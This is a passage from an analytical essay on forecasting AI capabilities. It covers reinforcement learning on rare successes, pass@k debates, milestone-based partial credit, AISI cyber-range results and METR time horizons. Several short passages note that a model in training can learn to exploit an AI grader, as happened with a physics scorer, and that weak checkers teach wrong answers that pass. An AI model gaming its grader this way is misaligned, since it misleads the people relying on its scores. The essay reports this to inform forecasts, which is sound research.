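In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested whether this count predicts what a model learns. They trained small language models from scratch on nine million text games in which a player must get past obstacles such as a locked chest. Two tools lie next to each obstacle. The usual tool for the chest, a key, works 80% of the time. In a few games the lock has changed, and only the other tool, such as a hammer, works. The player sees the same message whenever the key fails, so it can't tell bad luck from a changed lock. In the version with rare changes, the best strategy is to switch tools after the key fails twice.

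The researchers varied how often the games showed a player switching after two failures, from once in 23 decisions to once in 23,000. They then trained the models with a simple form of GRPO, usually for 102,400 attempts, and rewarded them for leaving the room within a step limit.

Nine out of ten runs with small groups learned the switch when the games showed it once in 23 decisions, but none of 90 runs did when the games showed it once in 232 decisions or less often. In those 90 runs, training cut the switch's remaining probability by between a quarter and a half, because the key usually worked and kept earning rewards.

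In 138 of 210 training runs, the model learned to switch tools after a failure on none of the nine kinds of obstacle tested. In 53 runs it learned to switch on all nine, and only 19 runs fell in between. In one successful run, the model learned a general habit of switching after failures. Its chance of switching rose by 93 percentage points on an obstacle where it had never tried the other tool during training.

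The expected number of successful groups, calculated before training, predicted which runs would learn to switch. In a fit to 400 runs, one in ten learned with about 10 expected successful groups, half with about 35, and nine in ten with about 80. The total number of attempts was a worse predictor. With 102,400 attempts, nine out of ten runs learned with groups of 4 or 16, but only one out of ten did with groups of 256.

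The count also explained some of the complete failures. For the switch that models had encountered once in 232 decisions, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues raised the training budget to four or eight times the original. Of 20 runs, 15 learned the switch, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count. For a switch ten times rarer, the count predicts that half the runs would learn it with about 40 times the original budget. Splitting a budget into fresh starts lowered the success rate. Nine out of ten models learned to switch in one long run, but only three out of ten did so in any of eight short runs.

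The number 35 is specific to this puzzle world and training method. The largest models had 85 million parameters, and the researchers tested only one family of algorithms. Lowering the learning rate, which makes each training adjustment smaller, doubled or tripled the number of successful groups needed. Their fitted formula also failed to predict the threshold for model sizes left out of the fit. They wanted to repeat the test on OLMo-3-7B, a much larger model, but it could not play whole games reliably. We therefore can't infer from this study that 159 successful groups would teach a large model to prove theorems. More broadly, whether training can make a rare success common may depend on the training budget.

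### How the starting model limits training

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, studied a simplified mathematical model in which each problem has one correct answer. If the model gives that answer with probability α before training and developers will accept an error rate of ε afterwards, the number of attempts that need checking grows roughly in proportion to

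1/α + 1/ε

With a starting rate of 0.1% and a target of 90%, the first term is 1,000 and the second is 10, so finding the first successes accounts for almost all of the total.

Training takes too many attempts to be feasible if the model is no better than random on a long answer. With 10 options at each of 20 steps, a random answer is right once in 10^20 attempts on average. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that training with a reward only for the final answer can require a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the answer's length. Rewarding each correct step avoids this, but it requires a checker that can judge unfinished work.

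Even a high starting rate doesn't guarantee that training will make success reliable. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, show that training makes a step more common only if attempts that include the step succeed more often than attempts that don't. A correct step may not meet this condition if the model usually makes a mistake later.

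Barzilai and colleagues give the example of a task with two steps. The input is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model then chooses 1 or 2 at each step. Choosing 1 both times is always right. Choosing 2 both times is right only when the input is 1, and mixed choices are always wrong. Suppose the model chooses 1 with probability p at each step. After a first choice of 1, it succeeds with probability p. After a first choice of 2, it succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2. Training therefore favours 1 only if p is greater than (1 − p)/2, or 1/3. They prove that a model above this threshold ends up with a success rate of 100%, while a model below it gets stuck at 50%.

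A model with p = 1/2 and a model with p = 1/6 both start with a success rate of 37.5% on this task. Training takes the first to 100% and the second to 50%. A forecaster who knew only their starting success rates could not tell them apart, but one who read their successful attempts would see that the second model mostly succeeds by a method that works half the time. The example is artificial, and real tasks may rarely have such a convenient wrong method, but it is still a good reason to examine a model's successful attempts as well as its success rate.

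### Does training add abilities or only make them more frequent?

Many researchers think reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at producing solutions it could already find. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made the best-known case for this view. It compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning.

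The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model was ahead by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Training had made some solutions more common and others too rare to find. Milletarì and Kundu's comparison of two Qwen models partly fits this pattern, since training raised the average success rate but barely changed the share of tasks solved in 20 attempts.

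One objection is that the original models might just be guessing the answers. To test this, Yue and colleagues read the model's reasoning on the hardest grade-school problems, where it was right less than 5% of the time. It had reached the right answer at least once on 25 of these problems, and on 24 of those it had produced at least one correct line of reasoning. They also found that distillation, a different kind of training in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger model, did add to the problems a model could solve.

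These findings still leave room for training gains that matter to a forecaster. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 0.5% to 50%, Yue and colleagues would say that the model could already solve it, but for somebody who needs the solution on the first attempt, the model has gone from useless to fairly useful.

In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 published models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with their versions from before reinforcement learning, and divided each change in pass@1 into three parts. Finishing means giving an answer before the token limit. Reliability means being right more often once an answer is given. Reach means solving problems that the original model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the problems for which the reverse was true.

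With limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. The original models closed most of the gap when they had more tokens, though a forecaster could mistake the change for better reasoning. Reliability on physics problems improved for all 16 models whose original versions already had enough tokens to finish. Reach accounted for at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets.

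Yang also checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem, and confirmed just five. Many of the others came from giving the original model too few attempts. In one group of 121 cases, it solved 87 after 56 more attempts.

The definition of reach is strict because it excludes any problem on which the original model ran out of tokens even once. Problems that the original model never solved but sometimes left unfinished accounted for between a tenth and a third of the improvement. Counting them toward reach would raise it above two points for only one of the models Yang rechecked, to 6.7.

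By contrast, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report a large gain from reinforcement learning in *AUXSPEC*. They trained models to turn a programming problem written in ordinary English into a formal specification, which states exactly what counts as a correct output. For a 27-billion-parameter model that had already been fine-tuned on examples, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on 300 new problems from 18.7% to 65.7%.

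The trained version solved more problems than the earlier version at every number of attempts up to 256. It solved 88.2% of the problems with eight attempts each, while the earlier version solved 85.7% with 256. With 256 attempts each, the trained version solved 33 problems that the earlier version did not, and the earlier version solved one that the trained version did not. The grading was imperfect, since it relied partly on other language models, but experts agreed with 90 of 100 specifications that it had accepted.

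Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, suggest that the order of training matters. They trained a one-billion-parameter model and applied reinforcement learning to versions saved during training. On grade-school mathematics, this raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When they fine-tuned the model on worked solutions first, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They think fine-tuning had already taught the model the solutions to those questions, so there was little left to discover.

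Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned first, yet their model improved at every number of attempts, possibly because they used different problems for the two stages. They also gave partial rewards and trained the model to repair its failed attempts, and their experiment doesn't show which of these choices mattered most. Bansal and colleagues' results are weaker evidence of new abilities because they stopped at 32 attempts, and Yue and colleagues often saw the original model overtake the trained one only after that.

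In the puzzle experiment, the same algorithm made a rare action rarer when there were few successful groups and common when there were many. This could reconcile the two sides, since whether training adds to what a model can do in practice may depend on the budget and the starting rate as well as the method. On the published mathematics and physics models, though, most of the evidence favours Yue and colleagues.

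### Predicting the result before training

If training mostly builds on successes a model already has, pass@k before training should help predict the result. Bansal and colleagues plotted pass@k before and after reinforcement learning for many saved versions of their models, on grade-school and competition mathematics. Versions with higher pass@k before training generally had higher pass@k afterwards.

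Large improvements could start from a low success rate. Further training raised one early version's single-attempt success rate on grade-school problems from about 2% to about 18%. That version had seen four billion tokens, 8% of the planned training text. Some runs from such early versions did not improve at all, and the 18% figure excludes them.

Pass@k predicted a model's performance after reinforcement learning better than it predicted the size of the gain. A four-billion-parameter model started higher on competition mathematics than the one-billion-parameter model but did not gain more from reinforcement learning. Adding ten billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to the smaller model's pre-training made its gains much larger. Two models with the same success rate may therefore respond differently to training if one has seen more relevant material.

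### Giving hints when the starting rate is near zero

Developers can also raise the success rate during training by giving the model part of the solution. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with four billion parameters. They collected mathematics problems that the model had failed 128 times in a row. For each, they looked for the shortest opening of a human-written solution that let the model finish the problem at least once. They then trained the model on the problems both with and without these openings.

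The table shows success on the hard problems without hints. Qu and colleagues also tried adding 1,000 easier problems to the training set.

| Training problems | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Hard | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| Hard, with hints | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| Hard and 1,000 easier | 2.2% | 25.1% |
| Hard and 1,000 easier, with hints | 14.0% | 36.4% |

Problems that the model failed 128 times in a row still had an average success rate of about 0.6%, and ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to 13.6%. The hints helped most when the training set included easier problems. Without hints, the model improved on the easier problems but made little progress on the hard ones. Qu and colleagues attribute this to interference, in which successes on easy problems dominate the adjustments to the model. Developers usually train on a mixture of problems, so a model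 may still make little progress on a hard problem with a measurable success rate.

The model had trained on the hard problems in the table, so some of the improvement could come from remembering answers. But pass@1 also rose on problems from the HMMT 2025 competition, from 31.0% with training on hard problems alone to 37.8% when hints were added to that training.

Two other ways of encouraging exploration did not help. Rewarding more varied token choices made the model's output increasingly random. Training the model to maximise pass@k instead of pass@1 failed because pass@k is close to zero when the model almost never succeeds.

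Cai and colleagues instead used solutions written by a stronger model. They gave their models 256 attempts at each problem to find problems at or just beyond the limit of what the models could solve. They fine-tuned on solutions to 20 of these problems, applied reinforcement learning, and repeated the process for three rounds. Across five models with seven or eight billion parameters, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that models can learn new solutions from a stronger model.

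Yang's results are less encouraging. Two published models trained with hints or partial solutions gained at most 1.8 percentage points in reach. In a small experiment with an eight-billion-parameter model, Yang also supplied the physical reasoning needed to set up hard problems. None of the four methods Yang could evaluate did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on new problems. The training was short, so longer runs might have changed the result.

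Partial rewards can also provide a training signal when no attempt succeeds. Wang and colleagues gave a specification 0.1 if it failed to compile, 0.2 if it compiled but failed the tests, and higher rewards for some later stages. During training, 37% of the larger model's groups of attempts on the specification task had no complete success. In 88% of those groups, the attempts still earned different rewards, so the model could learn from them.

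### What this means for a forecast

Reinforcement learning can raise a success rate much faster than scaling alone would. Wang and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter model went from 18.7% to 65.7% after one pass through 13,637 training tasks. Under the task scaling law with a slope of 0.3, the same rise would require about 100 times as many parameters. This comparison is rough, because the law fits a single task better than an average over many. But a forecast based only on model size could be years too late if developers train on the task.

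A forecaster can use pass@256 before training as an optimistic estimate of pass@1 after training. This estimate is almost 100% for the erratic model, which solves every task 10% of the time, but still 10% for the narrow model, which always solves the same ten tasks out of a hundred. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms and found that all of them left pass@1 well below the estimate. Even in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, pass@1 after training was 20 percentage points below it.

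The estimate is more useful for a model that has not yet been trained on similar tasks. If a developer has already used reinforcement learning heavily on a kind of problem, a 2% success rate may already include the easy improvements. In that case, I expect further training to raise the rate more slowly than it would for a model that reached 2% without such training.

A score of zero in an evaluation doesn't rule out a rapid rise either. Even if a model succeeds only once in 100,000 attempts, a developer would expect about 100 successes in ten million training attempts, which might be enough for the model to start learning.

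Improvement on the training problems may not carry over to others. When Yang's model trained repeatedly on 60 hard physics problems, its success rate on them rose from 10% to 28%, but it did not improve on 293 other hard problems. But in the puzzle world, a successful run usually learned to switch on every kind of obstacle. A forecast about a whole field of work needs evidence of similarly broad improvement.

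Making a rare success common through training depends on a reliable checker. If false passes outnumber the rare real successes, training will mostly teach the model to produce wrong answers that pass.

Many important tasks have no such checker, such as choosing a good research question or judging whether a policy is wise. Developers can ask another model to grade the work, but the model in training may learn to exploit the grader. This happened in Yang's experiment when a scorer rewarded the model for describing the physics of a problem correctly. For tasks without a checker, a low success rate is much weaker evidence that the rate will rise rapidly, and progress may lag behind progress on mathematics and programming.

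But the set of checkable tasks can grow. Checking a formal specification in Lean used to require a separate proof for each test case, and these proofs were often too hard to automate. Wang and colleagues made specifications executable so that a computer could run the tests, which gave them the reward they needed for training. A forecast for a task without a checker should allow for the chance that somebody builds one.

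## Does finishing parts of a task predict finishing all of it?

By giving partial rewards, Wang and colleagues could train a model on groups of attempts in which none fully succeeded. Evaluators likewise use partial credit to get information from failed attempts. If two models each fail a long task 20 times, both have a success rate of zero, but one may have stopped at the second step every time and the other at the ninth. Counting completed steps shows this difference long before either model finishes the task. A forecaster then has to convert that count into a probability of finishing.

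### Multiplying the steps

A milestone is a checkpoint that marks progress through a task, such as finding the faulty line in a program. Suppose an agent has to pass n milestones in a fixed order, and let pᵢ be its conditional success rate at milestone i, meaning its chance of passing that milestone once it has passed all the earlier ones. The chance of finishing is then

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If an agent must pass five milestones in order and has a 60% chance of passing each one it reaches, it finishes the whole task in 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of attempts. On average it passes 0.6 + 0.6² + … + 0.6⁵, or about 1.4, of the five milestones.

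Measuring each milestone separately gives a more precise estimate when computation is limited. Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes each 5% of the time, so it finishes the task about once in 400 attempts. An evaluator who makes 100 complete runs has a 78% chance of seeing no success, and only about five runs will get far enough to test the second milestone. If the evaluator instead makes 100 attempts at the first milestone and another 100 from a point where the agent has already passed it, they can expect about five successes at each. The variance of the estimated completion rate is then nearly ten times lower, for roughly the same computation.

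### One hard step

The average number of milestones passed can hide a step that almost always fails. The table compares four imaginary agents on the five-milestone task.

| Rate at milestones 1 to 4 | Rate at milestone 5 | Average milestones passed | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 1.38 | 7.8% |
| 60% | 1% | 1.31 | 0.13% |
| 90% | 1% | 3.10 | 0.66% |
| 90% | 90% | 3.69 | 59% |

The second agent finishes one-sixtieth as often as the first, but its average is only about 5% lower. An evaluator would need about 3,000 runs of each agent for that difference in averages to reach two standard errors. The third agent still finishes less than once in 100 attempts, even though it passes more than twice as many milestones as the second, which looks like rapid progress. This is an extreme case of the slowdown on multi-step tasks, where the slowest-improving step increasingly determines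 the overall success rate.

The position of the hard step matters too. If it came first, the second agent would pass only 0.02 milestones on average, which would make the problem obvious.

A blocking step can also make a forecast date too late. If a better tool raised the third agent's success rate at the last milestone from 1% to 60%, the agent would finish the whole task in 39% of its runs instead of 0.66%. But the average number of milestones it completes would rise only from 3.1 to 3.5.

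### Two methods from Google DeepMind

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind testing for dangerous capabilities used milestones to estimate success rates too low to observe directly. If an agent never finished a task, they multiplied its conditional success rates on the milestones. If it never passed a particular milestone, they used a method called expert best-of-N.

In expert best-of-N, the model proposes N next actions each time it acts, and the evaluator ranks them by how likely the model was to produce them. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first action that would make progress. The further down the expert goes, the more help the model needed. DeepMind measured this help in bits, counting one bit for picking the top action and more for picking a lower one. Each bit halves the model's estimated chance of finishing.

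Other researchers later tried both methods on ten computer tasks, mostly with GPT-4o, and compared the estimates with the results of 100 complete runs of each task. The milestone estimates were mostly accurate when a run counted as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order. But people worried about a dangerous capability care whether the agent completes the task, even if it skips milestones. When every run with a correct final answer counted as a success, the milestone estimates tended to be too low. For seven of the ten tasks, the true rate fell outside the confidence interval. On one scripting task, the estimate was 0.1% and the true rate was 3%.

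Success rates on milestones can underestimate how often an agent finishes the whole task, because the agent can reach the goal by a route that skips them. Suppose the expected route has two steps, each with a 20% chance of success, so it works 4% of the time. Suppose also that a shortcut the evaluator didn't think of works 10% of the time. If the agent can try both routes and their chances of success are independent, it finishes in nearly 14% of attempts.

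Agents also recover from mistakes. Suppose a task has five steps and an agent has a 60% chance of passing each one on a single try. If the agent gets a second try at each step, it passes each one 84% of the time and finishes the whole task in 42% of its runs. An evaluator who stopped each attempt at the first error would predict 8%.

Estimates also depend on where the later attempts start. On the scripting task, only seven of 100 attempts passed the first milestone, and all seven had produced poor work that made the second milestone harder. When the researchers restarted the second milestone from a human-written solution, the overall estimate rose from 0.1% to 4.3%. That was too high, so the method doesn't even give a reliable lower limit.

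Expert best-of-N did worse. It estimated a 5% success rate for a debugging task that the agent solved in 40% of runs, and close to zero for another that the agent solved in 25%. The method counts at least one bit for every action, however easy, so an agent that needed ten actions and never failed would get an estimate of about 0.1%. A better formula for converting bits into probabilities wouldn't fix this, because adding enough trivial actions to an easy task gives it the same number of bits as a hard one.

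The researchers proposed having the expert count how many of the suggested actions would make progress, instead of noting how far down the list the first such action appears. This gave 30% for the debugging task. They still thought only complete runs were reliable enough for important decisions. Most of their tasks had success rates high enough to measure directly, so the test is weaker evidence about the very rare successes that DeepMind's methods were meant for.

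### Subtasks that are not steps

Partial credit is even harder to interpret when the parts of a task don't lead to one another. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave AI agents five research problems taken from machine-learning papers published in 2025. The agents received each paper's data, scoring scripts and existing methods, but not the new method the paper introduced. Their main goal was to beat the existing methods.

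An agent based on GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, made three runs at each problem, with up to 12 hours per run. It completed 26.5% of the subtasks on average, but beat the best existing method in only one of 15 runs. In that run, it also beat the paper's new method. With so few runs, the true success rate could be from 0.2% to 32%.

The 26.5% is a poor basis for predicting the main result. A subtask counted as complete if the agent produced a valid result, however bad, and most subtasks just applied the same method to a different dataset or setting. The agent completed its largest share of subtasks, 33%, on a reinforcement learning problem. Its average score on that problem's main goal was 14% of the original paper's, the lowest of the five problems.

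Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did much better overall with a newer model, but its results show the same mismatch. On one problem it completed 17% of the subtasks but reached 98% of the paper's score. On another it completed every subtask but reached only 17% of the paper's score. The 98% result still missed the main goal of beating the best existing method, which had scored about 99%.

To find what limited the GPT-5 agent, Garikaparthi and colleagues also described the paper's new idea to it and let it do the rest. Subtask completion rose to 56%, but the agent still didn't beat the existing methods on any problem. This suggests that carrying out an idea was a bigger obstacle than thinking of one, although they did only one such run per problem.

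### Steps and completions in a 32-step exercise

AISI's cybersecurity exercises are closer to the five-milestone example because their steps form a sequence. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first full completions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the exercise in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

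Other models followed within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 finished the task in two of ten attempts, and The Decoder reports that it averaged about 22 steps. In July, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and AISI published results for two Chinese models and the leading American ones.

The last column of the table gives the completion rate that each average would imply if every step were equally hard. For example, an average of 16 steps would require a conditional success rate of 95.33% at each step, which gives a completion rate of about 22% (0.9533 to the 32nd power).

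| Model | Results published | Average steps | Full completions | Rate implied by equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 11 | none reported | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 22% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 25% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | about 22 | 2 of 10 | 46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 | 46% |
| Leading US models | July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 80% |

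Models that completed more steps also finished more often, so partial credit ranked them well, but it was less good at predicting how often they would finish. The four models with separate counts together finished six of 40 attempts, compared with about 14 expected if every step had been equally hard. Probably either later steps were harder or long runs used up their token budgets. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still completing more steps as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens, so some of its unfinished runs may only have needed more tokens.

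A forecaster could have got the date of the first full completion badly wrong by extrapolating the average number of steps completed. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, which puts Opus 4.5 at about 11 steps. Opus 4.6, released in early February 2026, averaged 16. A straight line through those two points reaches all 32 steps in late September 2026, but the first full completions came in April. The average reaches 32 only when every run succeeds, and some runs finish long before then.

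In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported further gains without a new model release. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten attempts at the first exercise and three of ten at a second, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before. The April version had got stuck in an earlier part of Cooling Tower, and AISI warned at the time that this didn't show the model was bad at the later, industrial part, which the attempts had hardly tested.

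GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of "The Last Ones" and then stalled. AISI points out that step counts can't show whether a model stalls because one step is too hard or because it plans poorly over long runs. The difference matters for a forecast because a model held back by one step could improve abruptly, whereas poor planning would keep causing failures at later steps.

The joint assessment also includes a model that earned substantial partial credit without completing any task. CAISI gives Kimi K3 a score of 32% on a benchmark of 41 software security tasks, but the model didn't reach the final milestone on any of them. The leading models reached it on an average of 20 tasks. Kimi K3's result is consistent with a true completion rate of up to about 7%, so the 32% score is weak evidence of how close it was to completing the tasks.

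*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at AISI's hardest cyber exercise, while the two newer models succeeded in every run they completed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's chief executive had expected the exercise to remain unsolved for much longer. AISI did not build in a planned route to the goal, which makes it harder to choose milestones in advance. Forecasters may therefore have less partial credit to work with as tests become more realistic.

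### When partial credit is a useful guide

Partial credit predicts full completion well when the steps are about equally hard, every workable route passes through them, and failed runs stop at many different points. A rising average score then means a rising chance of finishing, and a forecaster can estimate that chance before any run succeeds. Partial credit is a poor predictor when most of it is for easy preparatory work, or when nearly all runs stop at the same step.

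Recording where each run stops is an easy way to look for a blocking step, but it may not be enough. In 100 runs, the agent with success rates of 60% at each of four milestones and 1% at the fifth would attempt the fifth about 13 times and probably fail every time. Thirteen failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 21% at that milestone. If the evaluator instead started the agent just before the fifth milestone 100 times and it always failed, its success rate there would probably be below 3%, and its chance of finishing the whole task below 0.4%.

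When an agent gets stuck partway through a task, an evaluator can start it just after the blocking step. If the agent usually finishes from there, learning to do that one step could make it succeed often, so a forecast should allow for a sudden rise in its success rate. If it gets stuck again a few steps later, getting past the first blocking step will raise its partial credit without making it much more likely to finish.

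## How far is occasional success from dependable success?

Claude Mythos Preview finished AISI's 32-step exercise in three of its first ten attempts. Those runs showed that it could do the exercise, but at that rate any single attempt would probably fail. A forecaster who sees occasional success still has to estimate when the model will succeed nearly every time.

One way to estimate how far a model is from dependable success is to look at how it does on shorter tasks. A model that finishes day-long jobs half the time may almost always finish ten-minute jobs. If the length of job that models can handle is growing at a known pace, forecasters can use the gap between ten minutes and a day to estimate roughly when models will finish day-long jobs dependably.

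### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. Agents usually work several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours.

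METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An agent then makes six attempts at each task, which a program scores. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b ln t

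Here t is the human time, p is the success rate, and a and b are constants that METR estimates for each agent. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, where odds of 4 mean four successes for every failure. The curve starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for long ones, and a larger b makes it fall more sharply.

In the original results, 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Both kinds of horizon had been doubling about every seven months.

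Progress has since sped up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months and 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR's previous task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

If both horizons keep doubling at the same pace, the 80% horizon reaches any given task length a fixed time after the 50% horizon does. When the 50% horizon is five times as long, the 80% horizon needs about 2.3 doublings to reach the 50% horizon's current length, or 16 months at the old pace and a little over eight months at the new one.

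### A constant risk of failure

An 80% success rate is still far from dependable, and METR does not report horizons for 99%. The philosopher Toby Ord proposes a way to estimate them in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (Forethought, 2025), assuming that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured by how long the task takes a human.

Let S(t) be the chance that the agent is still on course after t minutes, and let h be the risk per minute. In a short further stretch dt, the agent fails with probability h dt, so

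S(t + dt) = S(t)(1 − h dt)

This means that dS/dt = −hS, and therefore S(t) = e^(−ht). Radioactive atoms decay according to the same formula. The 50% horizon, T₅₀, is the agent's half-life and equals ln 2 / h. The horizon for any other success rate p is

T_p = T₅₀ × ln p / ln 0.5

The table applies this formula to an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours. The last column gives the time until each horizon reaches 27 hours, if all horizons double every 3.6 months.

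| Success rate | Horizon relative to the 50% horizon | Horizon for this agent | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 27 hours | none |
| 80% | about 1/3 | 8.7 hours | 6 months |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 4.1 hours | 10 months |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 23 minutes | 22 months |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 2.3 minutes | 34 months |

The formula multiplies success rates as the milestone calculation did, except that the number of steps is now proportional to the task's length. Doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work correctly has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

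The 22-month estimate depends on the assumptions that the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months and that the risk is constant. Ord estimated the delay for 99% at about four years because the doubling time was seven months when he wrote.

### Does the risk fall during a task?

Ord found that his one-constant curve fitted METR's data about as well as the two-constant logistic curve. He compared them by eye and called the result suggestive.

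The two curves differ in how the risk of failure changes during a task. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, b is very close to 1. If b is exactly 1, the logistic curve is S(t) = 1/(1 + t/T₅₀) and the risk per minute is 1/(T₅₀ + t), which halves by the time the agent reaches its 50% horizon. The curves are hard to tell apart on short tasks, but on a task ten times as long as the 50% horizon, the logistic curve gives a success rate of 9% and Ord's gives 0.1%. Rare successes on very long tasks are therefore good evidence about which curve is right.

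People seem to do better on long tasks than they would if their risk of failing stayed constant throughout a task. In METR's data, human success fell to 50% at about 1.5 hours. With a constant risk, it would fall to 6% at six hours and 0.4% at twelve, but it was still above 20% at twelve. (Forethought's essay gives 6.25% as the prediction for twelve hours, but that is the figure for six, so the gap is larger than the one in the essay.) For AI agents, the evidence of this pattern in METR's data is much weaker. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon, rather than the third expected under a constant risk, and measurement noise could explain the difference.

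Success rates on job tasks outside METR's set depart much more from the pattern expected under a constant risk of failure. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) had experienced workers grade AI answers to thousands of text-based tasks. At an average success rate of 60%, making a task ten times as long lowered success by 6.6 percentage points. Under a constant risk, success would have fallen from 60% to 0.6%.

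One explanation keeps Ord's model of a task as a chain of subtasks, where failing any one means failing the task. The risk of failure per minute is then constant only if the number of critical subtasks grows in proportion to the task's length. Mertens and colleagues instead let the number grow as a power of the length. With an exponent of 0.5, a task ten times as long has only about three times as many critical subtasks, so a 60% success rate on the shorter task falls to 20% on the longer one. Ord suggests another possible explanation for humans, who may be better at correcting subtasks they failed earlier.

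The risk can also appear to fall when it doesn't fall within any task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half of its tasks and ten hours on the other half. It succeeds on about 47% of one-hour tasks and about 44% of two-hour tasks. The success rate drops only slightly because the agent already fails nearly all of the harder tasks when they are one hour long. Ord points out that mixing people of different ability would have the same effect on the human curve.

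If the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, long tasks become easier to complete, but dependable success is harder to reach because more of the risk comes at the start. A standard formula for the chance of success on a task of length t is then S(t) = e^(−Ct^κ), with κ below 1. The fivefold gap between METR's 50% and 80% horizons corresponds to a κ of about 0.7. This makes the 99% horizon about 1/400 of the 50% horizon, instead of the 1/70 implied by a constant risk. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the 99% horizon is four minutes, and the delay between 50% and 99% success at a given task length grows from 22 months to 31.

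### Half of the tasks or half of the time

A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could come from a narrow agent, which always solves the same half of them, or from an erratic one, which has a 50% chance on each. Researchers can distinguish these cases with all-k success, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, which some papers write as pass^k. It equals p^k for a single task with a success rate of p, and researchers average it over a set of tasks. With five attempts, all-k success is 50% for the narrow agent and 3% for the erratic one.

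Ord assumes that all tasks of the same length have the same success rate, which would make every agent erratic. An agent would then be as likely to get a one-hour task right five times in a row as to complete one five-hour task.

Real agents lie between the two cases. METR's example is GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its success rate on the mixed tasks was 50%, its chance of succeeding in all of six attempts at a task, averaged across these three groups, was 34%. For an agent with a 50% chance on every task, it would be 1.6%.

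*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examines repeated attempts by 26 AI systems at 228 tasks. In 83% of cases, a system got the same result every time it attempted a given task. If success depended only on the task's length and chance, the figure would have been about 60%.

A 50% success rate at a given task length comes largely from differences between tasks. To become dependable at two-hour tasks, GPT-5's successors therefore had to solve tasks that GPT-5 never solved.

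Six successes in six attempts don't establish that an agent is dependable, because an agent with a 90% success rate would get that result 53% of the time.

### How precise the horizons are

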